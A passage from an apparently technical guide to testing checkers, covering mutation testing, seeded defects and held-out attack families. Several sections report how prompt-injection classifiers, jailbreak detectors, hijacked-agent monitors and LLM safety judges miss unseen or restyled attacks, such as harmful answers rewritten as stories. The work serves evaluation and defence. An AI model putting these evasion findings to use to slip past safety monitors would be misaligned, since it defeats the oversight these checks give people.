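A rule can also be wrong even though it has a test. The SendGrid rule described earlier misses every key that ends in a hyphen. A test with a key that ends in a letter would fail if that rule were deleted, so the rule would count as covered. To find such faults, a tester has to make smaller changes to the rule, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to".

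Philipp (2026) did this in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* for a program that reads mathematical queries on behalf of a proof checker. AI agents had written both the program and its tests. The original tests missed 15 of 18 targeted changes, and three of those 15 could have led the checker to certify a false claim. One of the three confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and another used the wrong rounding rule. The agents then added 101 tests, which caught all 18 changes, though this gain is partly built in, as Hill's was.

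Some mutants that survive finer changes are not dangerous. Philipp also made 492 working mutants of code that carried formal proofs of correctness, and the proofs failed, as they should, for 396. Of the 96 survivors, 32 only made a checker reject more than it should, 25 affected parts whose output something else checks, and 10 behaved like the original. The few serious ones affected the last step, where the program prints its verdict. One mutant printed "verified" for every proof it had rejected, and the formal proofs still passed until Philipp's agents extended them to cover that step.

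Even a full set of common changes misses some faults. Hill cites a study by Just and colleagues that examined 357 real faults in five programs and found that 17% had no counterpart among the mutants that common tools produce.

Hill's figures come from one verifier, and Hill wrote the verifier, the tests, the mutation tool and the list of exclusions. The bundles in the registry also all come from Hill's projects, so the auditor's findings are the only outside evidence. Hill proposes, but has not yet tried, choosing a different set of changes in advance and scoring the existing tests against them. This would show whether the 75 tests had improved anything beyond their own targets. These limitations don't affect the ceiling of one deletion per bad example, which follows from the logic of the test, but the 0.330 might be much higher or lower for other verifiers.

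### Checkers without separable rules

A trained classifier or a language model acting as a judge has no line of code that rejects an item for one particular reason. If the model is closed, the team can't change its internals at all. The team can still switch off parts of the system around the model.

The code around the model is a good place to start. It builds the prompt, reads the answer, compares the score with a threshold and handles empty answers. The team can list these steps and break them one at a time, for example by moving the threshold so that nothing fails or by treating unreadable answers as passes. In the coffee brand's ordering assistant, removing the grading model would have left all 220 verdicts unchanged, and an engineer who tried it would have found in minutes that the gate did not use the model's scores.

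The team can also replace the whole model with a trivial substitute. Yin and colleagues require their test cases to expose three of these: a checker that always accepts, one that always refuses, and one that accepts only the reference solution. If a company's tests still pass when a stub that always answers "safe" replaces its safety classifier, those tests don't show whether the classifier works.

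Many model judges work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Deleting a criterion may leave the judge's behaviour unchanged, because the model may not depend on the text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,000 medical conversations that kept the conversation and the answer fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time. The judge tested did so in only 16.8% of the pairs with answers from the model Gemma and 32.2% of those with answers from LLaMA. Another language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

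Criteria are easier to isolate when they are scored separately. *Mubric* (2026) has the judge score each rubric item independently, to reduce interference between them. The team can then remove an item's influence on the verdict by dropping its score from the total. If the judge has to read the whole rubric at once, the team can instead measure a criterion's effect by collecting bad items that break only that criterion, running the judge on them several times with the criterion and several times without it, and comparing the detection rates. If the judge catches 90% either way, it is catching them for some other reason, and the team should not rely on the wording of that criterion to catch them.

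Systems with several layers allow a cleaner experiment. He and Liu compared their full checker with three weakened versions, which differed only in lacking some of its reasons for rejecting a program. Whenever a verdict changed, it was therefore because the full checker rejected a program that the weakened one accepted. The same method works for a chatbot with one classifier on its input and another on its output. Suppose that, of 100 harmful requests, the input classifier stops 80, the output classifier would stop 70, and 60 of the requests are in both groups. Together they stop 90. Without the input classifier the system stops 70, and without the output classifier it stops 80, so the input classifier adds only 20 and the output classifier only 10. This shows what each layer adds on those 100 requests, but not which patterns inside either classifier are responsible.

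## Seeding defects into what the checker reads

Switching off rules can't reveal a rule that nobody wrote, and a closed model judge has no rules to switch off. A team can get past both limits by changing what the checker reads instead of the checker itself. The team puts a known fault, called a seeded defect, into a good item and sees whether the checker flags it.

For the invented credential scanner, the good item could be an ordinary commit that contains no credentials, and the seeded defect could be a cloud key added to one of its files. The stored file in the nightly test is already one such case. Seeding produces hundreds, with credentials in different forms and places, and the team knows what is wrong with each.

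### The procedure

1. Collect good items from the checker's ordinary input, run the checker on them and keep its reports.
2. Apply one defined change to a copy of an item, and log what changed and where.
3. Confirm, without using the checker, that the changed item is bad.
4. Run the checker on the changed item. Count a detection only if a new alarm matches the logged change.
5. Report the detection rate separately for each kind of change.

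The reports from step 1 matter because a checker may already flag something in the original. If the scanner flags a random-looking test string in the unchanged commit, that alarm doesn't show that it caught the key.

People are most tempted to skip step 3, but it is needed because a change meant to make an item bad may do nothing or even improve it. A string that only looks like a key, for example, might be malformed, and the scanner would be right to ignore it. The scanner's engineers could instead create real keys on a test account, confirm that each one logs in, and revoke them afterwards.

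### Leaks planted in Android apps

*Discovering Flaws in Security-Focused Static Analysis Tools for Android using Systematic Mutation* (Bonett, Kafle and colleagues, 2018) applied this procedure to tools that look for data leaks. Such a tool reads an app's code and traces private information from where the app obtains it to where the app sends or stores it.

The basic seeded leak was a short piece of code that read the phone's time zone and wrote it to a log. The muSE system varied mainly where this code went. It put leaks at the start of every method and in code that Android runs only in response to an event, such as a button press. Some leaks read the data in one such piece of code and wrote it out in another, and some copied the data one character at a time before writing it out.

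muSE planted 7,584 leaks in seven open-source apps. A second program then operated the apps automatically and confirmed that 2,026 of the leaks ran. The researchers dropped the other 5,558, since code that never runs leaks nothing. Some of those may have been genuine leaks that the program failed to reach, so the remaining set probably leans towards leaks that are easy to trigger.

The tools DroidSafe, FlowDroid and Argus missed 4.1%, 48.7% and 73.1% of the 2,026 confirmed leaks, respectively. The researchers traced FlowDroid's 987 misses to 13 undocumented flaws. One concerned fragments, building blocks that more than 90% of popular Android apps use. The developers of at least 13 other research tools extended the version of FlowDroid that had this flaw, and none of them acknowledged it.

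The 13 flaws are a more reliable result than the 48.7% miss rate. If muSE had planted twice as many leaks in fragments, FlowDroid's miss rate would have risen even though the tool hadn't changed. The rate describes only these seeds, which were not sampled from the leaks that occur in real apps.

### Misused cryptography

In *Why Crypto-detectors Fail*, Ami, Cooper and colleagues (2021) tested checkers that flag unsafe uses of cryptography in Java programs. To base the seeds on documented mistakes, they first collected 105 kinds of misuse from 40 research and industry sources. They chose 19 of these and wrote 12 general ways to vary how a programmer might express them. Their system, MASC, then generated 20,303 mutants from 13 Android apps and four parts of a large Java project in about 15 minutes.

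One of the misuses is requesting DES, an old and insecure cipher. A Java program requests a cipher by name, and Java accepts "des" as well as "DES". The detector CryptoGuard flagged "DES" but missed "des". Another detector, which the paper keeps anonymous, flagged the name when it was written directly in the request but missed it when the program stored it in a variable first.

The nine detectors missed an average of 7,540 mutants each. The researchers drew 350 of the missed mutants at random and found 19 distinct flaws behind them. They counted a flaw only if the detector's documentation claimed to cover that misuse, and they reproduced each one in a minimal program to make sure nothing else in the app had caused the miss.

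Several detectors shared the same flaws, which gave 76 combinations of flaw and detector. Ami and colleagues also tested each combination with the plainest version of the misuse. In 31 combinations, the detector missed even that version. In the other 45 (59%), the detector caught the plain version but missed the varied one, so a test set with one plain example of each misuse would not have revealed the flaw.

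Some of the variations look contrived, such as one in which the program writes "DE$S" and then deletes the dollar sign. PVS-Studio made the same complaint about synthetic tests. But when the researchers searched public code and programmers' forums, they found counterparts for all but two of the 19 flaws. In one forum post, a developer who wanted Google's app store to accept an unsafe certificate check listed several attempts, and one matched a seed exactly. The search shows that people write such code, but it can't show how often.

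The makers of the detectors disagreed about which of these cases their tools should catch. Xanitizer's developers included only what a program can easily work out without running the code. The maintainers of two other detectors wanted to see a pattern frequently in real projects before changing anything. A team should decide which cases its checker ought to catch before seeding defects, because otherwise it will have to decide whether each miss counts.

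MASC also imitated developers who want to hide a misuse, for example behind a condition that looks like a security check but is always true. All these seeds were fixed in advance, so they test the checker less thoroughly than an author who sees its verdicts and revises.

The most damaging problem, found before anyone had analysed a missed mutant, was that CryptoGuard could not handle Android apps whose code is split across several files, as it is in most apps built since 2014. It detected only 871 of the 2,515 Android mutants. It also skipped any part of an app whose package name ended in "android", which excluded the LastPass and LinkedIn apps. The researchers repaired both faults before taking their measurements. Hill observes that changing the detectors' input did not reveal these gaps. A checker reports nothing both when it never opens a file and when it fails to recognise a defect. A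 team can distinguish the two cases by adding an obvious defect to each file as a positive control.

### Rewriting a bad item without repairing it

Metamorphic testing starts from an item that is already bad. The tester rewrites it so that it looks different but means the same, and expects the same verdict. If *T* is a rewrite that preserves meaning, the checker should satisfy

verdict(*T*(*x*)) = verdict(*x*).

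The rewritten item is as bad as the original, so the tester doesn't need to label it again. Mishra ran a test of this kind by comparing the same key in a quoted assignment and in a configuration file. The method also works on good items. If a harmless rewrite of a good item triggers a new alarm, the alarm is probably false.

A checker's own repair history is a good source for the rewrites. In *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2024) studied 350 past errors that developers had confirmed and fixed in the Java analysers PMD, SpotBugs and SonarQube. They found 270 false alarms and 80 misses. The record probably understates the misses, because users see false alarms but rarely notice misses.

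The largest group, 125 errors, came from cases the rule's author had not thought of. Another 101 came from features of Java or its libraries that the analyser did not handle. Many of the triggers were small. One PMD rule flagged a constant set to 42 but not the same constant set to (42). Another flagged "a > 8" but missed "a > 3 + 5".

Cui and colleagues turned these findings into four kinds of rewrite and applied them to the 5,553 test programs that came with the three analysers. They found 14 new errors in the analysers, 12 of them misses. By publication, developers had confirmed 11 and fixed nine. Replacing an expression with an equivalent one exposed seven errors, and rewriting code in a newer, shorter notation exposed six. Giving two things the same name had caused trouble in the past but exposed no new errors, possibly because PMD's developers had recently rewritten the part responsible.

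*StaAgent* (Nnorom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used language models for most of this work. For each of 700 rules in five Java analysers, a model read the rule's description and wrote a small program that violated the rule. The model also wrote a test to trigger the bug, then rewrote the program in up to nine ways, such as adding a branch that never runs. The system kept a rewrite only if it behaved like the original on the same tests.

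One of these programs took the absolute value of a number that Java computes from a piece of text. Java's lowest integer has no positive counterpart, so Java returns a negative number as its absolute value. SpotBugs flagged the original program but stopped flagging it after the model added a branching statement that did not change the program's behavior.

The researchers confirmed 64 faults in the analysers' rules. In 43 cases the analyser flagged the original program but missed a rewrite of it, and in 21 it missed both. A plain metamorphic test can't find those 21 faults, because the analyser gives the same wrong result for both programs. *StaAgent* could find them because its tests supplied separate evidence that the original program was faulty.

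But most of the system's raw reports were wrong, and two authors had to check them by hand. With the model DeepSeek, the system reported 35 inconsistencies in SpotBugs, of which five were real. DeepSeek sometimes repaired the bug while rewriting the program, so SpotBugs was right to stop reporting it. With GPT-4o, six of seven such reports were real, but that model led to fewer discoveries overall. The automatic tests had accepted the repaired programs, so in practice step 3 of the procedure still needed people.

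An older tool, Statfier, found 25 faults in three of the same analysers, and Nnorom and colleagues missed 14 of them, so one set of rewrites can miss faults that another exposes.

### A judge that compares diagrams with descriptions

Seeding is particularly useful for model judges because the tester doesn't need access to the model. It is also harder to do well with them, because people often disagree about whether the work being judged is bad.

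In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) tested judges of class diagrams. A class diagram shows the main concepts in a planned system (classes), their properties (attributes) and the relationships between them. The judge reads the diagram alongside a written description of the system and lists the diagram's defects.

The researchers took 50 pairs of diagram and description and made 11 kinds of change to the diagrams, leaving the descriptions alone. This gave 547 mutants, since three changes had nothing to act on. Three language models, each with two different prompts, judged every mutant once. Over all 3,282 judgments, they detected 82.4% of the seeded defects. The rates for the separate kinds of change varied widely:

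| Change to the diagram | Detected |
|---|---|
| Remove an attribute | 62.3% |
| Remove a class | 72.6% |
| Remove a relationship | 72.8% |
| Reverse the direction of a relationship | 76.3% |
| Add a plausible class that the description does not justify | 76.5% |
| Add a plausible attribute that the description does not justify | 77.2% |
| Add an irrelevant relationship | 77.5% |
| Add a technical class | 86.6% |
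| Add a technical attribute | 92.6% |
| Add a class from an unrelated field | 95.8% |
| Add an attribute from an unrelated field | 97.8% |

The judges were worst at noticing omissions. They almost always noticed when something from another field had been added, which a reader can spot without studying the description closely.

The total therefore depends on the mixture. If a share *w*ₖ of the seeds is of kind *k*, and the judge detects a share *d*ₖ of that kind, the total is the sum of *w*ₖ·*d*ₖ. Take a set in which 80% of the seeds are unrelated attributes and 20% are missing ones. These judges would score 0.8 × 97.8 + 0.2 × 62.3, or about 91%. With the proportions swapped, they would score about 69%. A team that wants a better number only has to generate more of the easy seeds, and these are often the easiest to generate too. (The 11 rates in the table average 80.7%, slightly below the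 published total, even though each kind has almost the same number of mutants. The paper does not account for the difference.)

The scoring also favoured judges that raise many issues. A program compared each issue with a short description of the seeded defect and counted a detection if any issue was similar enough in meaning, so a longer list had more chances to match. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex had nearly the same detection rate, at 86.6% and 87.1%. But when people reviewed the issues these models raised about unaltered diagrams, they found only 35.5% of GPT-5 mini's to be valid, against 63.7% of GPT-5.3 Codex's. MASC's comparison with the report on the original would help, because it discards issues that the judge raises even without the seeded defect. A judge whose answers vary from run to run would need several runs on each version.

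The matching program also made mistakes. On 209 judgments that people had labelled, 86% of the detections it counted were real, and it recognised 95% of the real ones. If those rates held throughout, the true total would be 82.4% × 0.86 / 0.95, or about 75%. This correction is rough because all 209 judgments came from one of the three models.

The researchers inspected 79 difficult mutants by hand and concluded that the change had barely harmed ten of them. A good judge might reasonably ignore those ten, but the score counts them as misses. Reviewers also had difficulty labelling the issues in unaltered diagrams, and at first agreed on only 65% of them. A team that seeds defects for a judge of essays or medical answers should expect the same difficulty, and should have people check a random sample of the seeded defects.

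Even so, the seeded defects gave a usable ranking. Delcourt and colleagues compared every pair among the six combinations of model and prompt, and the detection rate put 11 of the 15 pairs in the same order as the human review. With so few combinations, this is modest support for using seeds to choose between judges, and it is not evidence that a judge would catch 82.4% of real mistakes.

### Whether seeded defects stand for real ones

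The study Hill cited for the faults that mutants miss, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* by Just, Jalali and colleagues, compares seeded faults directly with real ones, though for ordinary test suites and not checkers. The researchers collected 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared the program's tests with and without the test that exposes it. If that test also caught a mutant that the other tests had missed, they called the fault coupled to the mutant.

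By this measure, 73% of the real faults were coupled to at least one common kind of mutant. Another 32 faults would have needed stronger or new kinds. The remaining 63 faults (the 17% mentioned earlier) had no suitable kind of mutant. In 37 of those, the repair meant rewriting or modifying a wrong or incomplete algorithm, and no small, mechanical change produces a mistake like that.

The 73% is encouraging for people who write tests. Just and colleagues also found that test suites that caught more mutants tended to catch more real faults, even when the suites ran the same code. But a coupled fault may be harder to detect than its mutant. The link was also often weak, since the new test caught an average of only two additional mutants when it ran no additional code.

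The evidence is less favourable for checkers. In the study by Lipp and colleagues, even the best analyser missed a far larger share of real vulnerabilities than evaluations on synthetic bugs usually report. A checker usually looks for particular patterns, and whoever designs the seeds tends to think of the same ones. This problem is smaller when seeds are based on past misses, as in the study of 350 errors, or on documented misuse, as in MASC, but those seeds still come from mistakes that somebody has noticed.

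### Estimating how many real defects remain

Seeding also provides an estimate of how many real defects a checker has missed. The method is named after Harlan Mills, a software engineer at IBM, and works like estimating a fish population by tagging some fish and seeing how many in the next catch have tags.

Suppose a team seeds 100 defects in a large body of code. The checker finds 80 of them, along with 40 real defects that nobody had planted. If the checker finds real defects as readily as seeded ones, those 40 are 80% of the total. The estimate is

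40 × 100 / 80 = 50 real defects,

so about ten remain.

Chance affects this result only slightly. With 80 of 100 seeds found, the checker's true rate on such seeds is probably between 71% and 87%, which puts the estimate between 46 and 56. More seeds would narrow that range.

The assumption of equal difficulty can cause a much larger error. Let *d* be the detection rate on seeded defects, *r* the rate on real ones and *N* the true number of real defects. The checker finds about *rN* real defects, so Mills' formula estimates the total as *rN*/*d*, which is correct only if *r* equals *d*. Suppose the checker catches 80% of seeded defects but only 40% of real ones, which are harder to find. If it finds 40 real defects, the formula estimates a total of 50, with ten remaining, when the true total is 100 and 60 remain. Adding seeds does not help, because it only makes the measurement of *d* more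 precise and provides no information about *r*.

The 40 findings also have to be real defects. If ten of them are false alarms, the estimate drops to 30 × 100 / 80, or about 38.

Estimating each kind of defect separately removes some of the error. Imagine that 60 of the seeds were of an easy kind, of which the checker found 57, and 40 were of a hard kind, of which it found 23. That is the same 80 out of 100. If ten of the real defects it found were of the easy kind and 30 of the hard kind, the estimate becomes

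10 × 60/57 + 30 × 40/23 ≈ 63,

which leaves 23 undiscovered instead of ten. The seeds within each kind still have to be as hard to find as the real defects of that kind. And if there is a kind of defect that nobody thought to seed and the checker never catches, it adds nothing to any number in the formula, however many of them the code contains.

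## Testing classifiers and model judges on kinds of bad case they have not seen

To get some idea of how a checker would do against a new kind of bad case, a team can hide one known kind from everyone who builds or tunes the checker, then measure the share of those cases that the finished checker misses. The team has to use a known kind because nobody can create test cases for a kind they haven't thought of.

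Trained classifiers and model judges need this test most, because they have no list of rules an engineer could read to see what they cover.

### Why a random split flatters a learned checker

Developers usually test a classifier by shuffling their labelled examples, training on most of them and testing on the rest. The test examples are new to the classifier but often closely resemble ones it was trained on, because the attacks in a collection tend to come from a few templates, tools and authors.

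Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, tested a classifier for prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a language model will read so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. Akhi built a set of 5,441 attacks and harmless prompts and trained the classifier on a random 90% of the training pool. It classified the other 10% perfectly, but 70.1% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

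Akhi then kept three kinds of attack out of training: encoded instructions, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5% on a test in which these made up 488 of the 811 attacks. A classifier that called every prompt an attack would have scored 66.0%.

In a repeat of the experiment, the classifier caught every attack of the kinds it had trained on, even though the test used different documents and attack sentences. New wording alone therefore caused no misses. The classifier caught 88.1% of the split instructions but only 18.2% of the encoded ones. More examples of the familiar kinds would probably not have helped, since training on a quarter of the data gave about the same accuracy.

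A classifier can also learn to recognise where an example came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), the training data came from 18 public datasets, 11 of which contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. A classifier could label prompts from those 11 correctly just by recognising the dataset's formatting. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time.

Fomin compared the two ways of testing by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With shuffled data, a classifier that read the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.996. When each dataset in turn was held out of training and used as the test, it scored 0.912. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points, and several standard training methods for reducing reliance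 on shortcuts did not close it.

The shortcut can be as ordinary as the user's task. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.898 for a detector that used only metadata, such as which tools an AI agent had called. Its AUROC fell to 0.640 on tasks absent from training, because it had partly learned which tools go with which task.

### How to hold out a family

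The alternative is to split the data by family, a family being a whole kind of bad case:

1. **Group the bad cases.** The team sorts them by technique, template or source before splitting anything, and puts near-copies in the same group.
2. **Remove one family completely.** It must not appear in the training data, in the examples inside a judge's prompt, or in any set used for tuning. Harmless items that closely match the family, such as those from the same machine, go with it.
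3. **Build the checker from what remains.**
4. **Set the threshold on ordinary traffic.** The team decides what false-positive rate it can afford, scores a sample of harmless items from real use, and places the threshold so that only that share scores above it.
5. **Test.** The team records the miss rate on the held-out family and the false-positive rate on a second sample of ordinary traffic.
6. **Repeat for every family,** and report each miss rate separately as well as the average.

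How hard the test is depends largely on how a family is defined. If the engineers with the credential scanner held out only one provider's keys that end in a hyphen, the scanner would still have its rule for that provider. If they held out all of the provider's keys and wrote no rule for them, only the backup rule for random-looking strings could catch them. The second test is closer to what happens when a new provider appears.

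If a supplier has already trained the model, a team can't hold a family of cases out of the training data, but it can write new cases to test the model on. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

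Young suspects that the public prompts were in the training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many presented a harmful request as research or business. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful, while many of the public ones were harmless, so the 91.0% public score includes credit for not flagging harmless prompts. Because of these differences, the drop doesn't measure contamination, though it is a good reason to distrust the public score.

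### Agent-security detectors and unseen attacks

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, published in September 2026, King, Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of split on the same data. They recorded 4,047 sessions, some of them under attack, in which an AI agent used tools. Detectors could read the application's record (the tool descriptions, the user's prompt and the agent's transcript), the system calls (requests that programs make to the operating system), or both.

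In the mixed test, every kind of attack appeared in both training and test data. In the other test, the researchers held out each of seven attack families in turn, along with harmless sessions from the same tool servers. A selection of the AUROC scores shows how differently the detectors fared:

| Detector | Evidence | Mixed | Held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | Both | 0.988 | 0.850 |
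| TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables | Application only | 0.933 | 0.633 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the sessions | System calls only | 0.977 | 0.922 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the sessions | Both | 0.984 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3-235B, given 14 examples in its prompt | Both | 0.847 | 0.829 |

A team would build a different checker depending on which test it used. Adding the application's record to the system calls helped the fine-tuned Llama model slightly in the mixed test but lowered its score by 13 points on held-out families. XGBoost led Qwen3-235B by 14 points in the mixed test but by only two on held-out families, which is well within the margin of error. Qwen3-235B had not been trained on these sessions, so holding out families should affect it least.

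The held-out scores are imprecise, with standard errors between about 0.04 and 0.1. King and colleagues also do not report miss rates at a fixed false-positive rate, so their results rank the detectors but do not show how many attacks each would miss.

A detector can fail even on familiar attacks if the environment changes. When King and colleagues switched to a different agent program, the score for TabPFN with both kinds of evidence fell to 0.662. They traced the drop to one input, a count of temporary files. The original program wrote temporary files in every session, but the new one wrote none in 57% of sessions.

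In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (October 2026), Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki audited eleven published evaluations of detectors that read an agent's record of tool calls. Six of the evaluations reported no test on data from a second benchmark or source. The researchers then ran their own detectors on data with unfamiliar tools.

A neural network that used the sequence of tool names scored 0.936 when all the tools were known, compared with 0.830 for a simpler detector that did not use the names. As the researchers masked more names, the network's score fell, reaching 0.674 with all of them masked, while the simpler detector's score stayed at 0.830. A team choosing by the standard test would therefore pick the network, even though it does worse than the simpler detector when most of the tools are new.

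The network's false-positive rate also rose, from 4.5% to 73.7%, with the threshold unchanged. The network represented every unfamiliar tool with one "unknown" symbol that it had never been trained on. When the researchers randomly replaced some tool names with the symbol during training, the false-positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%, and the AUROC with all names masked rose to 0.794.

The hardest test was a benchmark the detectors had not been trained on. Five detectors trained on agent sessions from AgentDrift scored between 0.473 and 0.520 on sessions from AgentDojo, no better than guessing. The task was learnable, since a classifier that counts words reached 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo. But that classifier probably learned to recognize the wording of the attacks rather than what a hijacked agent does, because five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked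 sessions and in none of the harmless ones.

The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and labels, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the poor result. AlignmentCheck, a language-model monitor that was not trained on either benchmark, scored 0.930 on AgentDojo. But its developers had evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo, so that score may overstate its performance.

Detectors can sometimes catch families of attack they have not seen. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out four attack families in turn, and its detector caught an average of 99.98% of the held-out attacks with no false alarms. All four families try to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, so they may share signs that a detector can learn. A team can't tell in advance whether the families it faces are as similar.

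### Thresholds and false-positive budgets

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the checker fires. If *s*(*x*) is the score of item *x* and α is the false-positive rate the team can afford, the threshold *t* is the score that satisfies

share of harmless items with *s*(*x*) > *t* = α.

If the checker may wrongly flag up to 5% of harmless items, then with a sample of 1,000 such items the threshold lies between the 50th and 51st highest scores. This works only if the sample resembles the traffic the checker will receive.

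*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, November 2026) tested five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give harmful answers that it would normally refuse. Four of the detectors read a model's internal activity, and the fifth measured how unusual the text was. The researchers ran all five with four language models and twelve families of jailbreak.

The researchers set the detectors' thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 tidy instructions from a public dataset. On prompts from real users, the detector MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on the model. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% rate. A sample of 200 is small, but the researchers calculated that chance would explain a rate of only about 9%.

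Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the false alarms back to about 5% but also lowered detection. With Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the earlier success had depended on a threshold that caused false alarms the first test could not reveal.

The average also hid large differences between families with nearly equal AUROC. With Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.936 on a family called PAIR and 0.942 on one called SAA, but at the 5% false-positive limit it caught 76.8% of the PAIR prompts and only 11.4% of the SAA prompts. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that produce too many false positives to be usable, while a team has to choose one. Most SAA prompts scored just below the threshold used here. Lowering it enough to raise the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% let MTK catch all of them.

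The detectors did much worse with a budget of 1%. None of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average with any model. MTK had its best AUROC, 0.962, with Llama-3, but its average detection rate there was 17.4%. These were published attacks that were not designed to evade these detectors, so an attacker who adapts to a detector should succeed more often.

### Repairing a missed family

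A team that finds a family of bad cases that its checker often misses will want to add examples of it to the training data. Akhi added just 24 examples of encoded and split instructions, and accuracy on a test set of the remaining examples and harmless prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%.

The repair looked worse on 200 new prompts that used other encodings and ways of splitting. The classifier caught 96.0% of the encoded attacks, up from 23.3%, but it also flagged 90.7% of the harmless encoded prompts, up from 8.0%. The training data contained no harmless encoded prompts, so the classifier had learned to flag the encoding rather than the attack, a fault that only a test set with harmless lookalikes can reveal.

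Tehabsim and colleagues found that trying to improve a checker's detection of one family of prompts can also weaken its detection of others. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of reference examples, and the researchers replaced some of these with examples that resembled SAA. With Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With the model Mistral, detection of SAA fell, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

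After repairing the checker, the team has to rerun every family of bad cases and the false-positive test. The family that prompted the repair can still show whether the old fault has returned, but the checker has now seen it, so the team needs to hold out another family.

### Model judges and changes of style

For a language model that judges other models' answers, an unfamiliar kind of case can be nothing more than a familiar answer in a different style. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 answers that people had labelled, half of them harmful, and had another model rewrite them as bullet points, as news and as stories. People then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels, and for the stories they agreed with the originals every time. Four safety judges were less consistent:

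| Judge | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, story | False-positive rate, original | False-positive rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

With 50 harmful answers, each answer counts for two percentage points, so the smallest changes mean little. The HarmBench judge's misses rose from 6 to 18, which is harder to explain by chance. Nobody had designed the story style to deceive a judge. Bullet points made almost no difference to any of the four judges.

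*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) examined larger shifts, using 6,642 human labels. The answers came from four language models under five methods of attack and covered a range of harmful topics. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four judges did little better than chance on average. The HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time on answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to plain harmful requests. Accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic, and the effect of each attack depended on which model had answered. Averaging several judges helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes.

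These figures are lower than a judge would score on ordinary output because the researchers had people label only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This selection removed the plain refusals, which any judge can recognise, and kept the harmless answers that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. It also removed every harmful answer that StrongREJECT had missed. The study is therefore strong evidence about false alarms on difficult answers but much weaker evidence about misses.

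*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) reports more favourable results. Mu compared six judges with human labels on two sets of answers, the first with refusals included and the second without them. The best judge, JADES, was right 92.3% of the time on the first set and 95.2% on the second. The HarmBench judge was right 88.3% of the time on the first. JADES's result on the second set shows that at least one judge can do better than guessing on difficult answers.

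High accuracy on Mu's second set is less impressive than it looks, though, because only 73 of the 330 answers were harmful. The JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate there, yet more than a third of the answers it flagged were harmless. A judge's accuracy, whether 45% or 95%, applies only to the mixture of answers it was measured on.

### How a weak judge makes a system look safe

Developers often use a judge to estimate how frequently a chatbot gives harmful answers. Let *h* be the true share of harmful answers, *d* the judge's detection rate and *f* its false-positive rate. The judge will report a share of

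*p* = *d*·*h* + *f*·(1 − *h*).

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) derives the same formula for judges that mark answers as correct. If the judge never raises a false alarm, the measured rate of harmful answers is *d*·*h*, so a judge that misses half of the harmful answers yields half the true rate.

The ShieldGemma figures above give a more realistic case. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are harmful. In the original style, the judge would flag 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80, or 18%, of the answers as harmful. This is close to the true rate only because the false alarms nearly offset the misses. If the chatbot then started to answer in stories, the judge would flag 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80, or about 9%. The developers would see the measured rate fall by half, although 20% of the answers were still harmful.

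If the error rates are known, the formula can run backwards:

*h* = (*p* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, with the error rates estimated from answers that people have labelled. The labelled answers have to be the same kind as the ones under test. Correcting the result for the stories with error rates measured on stories recovers the true 20%. Using the rates measured on the original style instead gives (0.092 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10), or −2%, an impossible result that a reader might round to zero and take to mean "no harmful answers".

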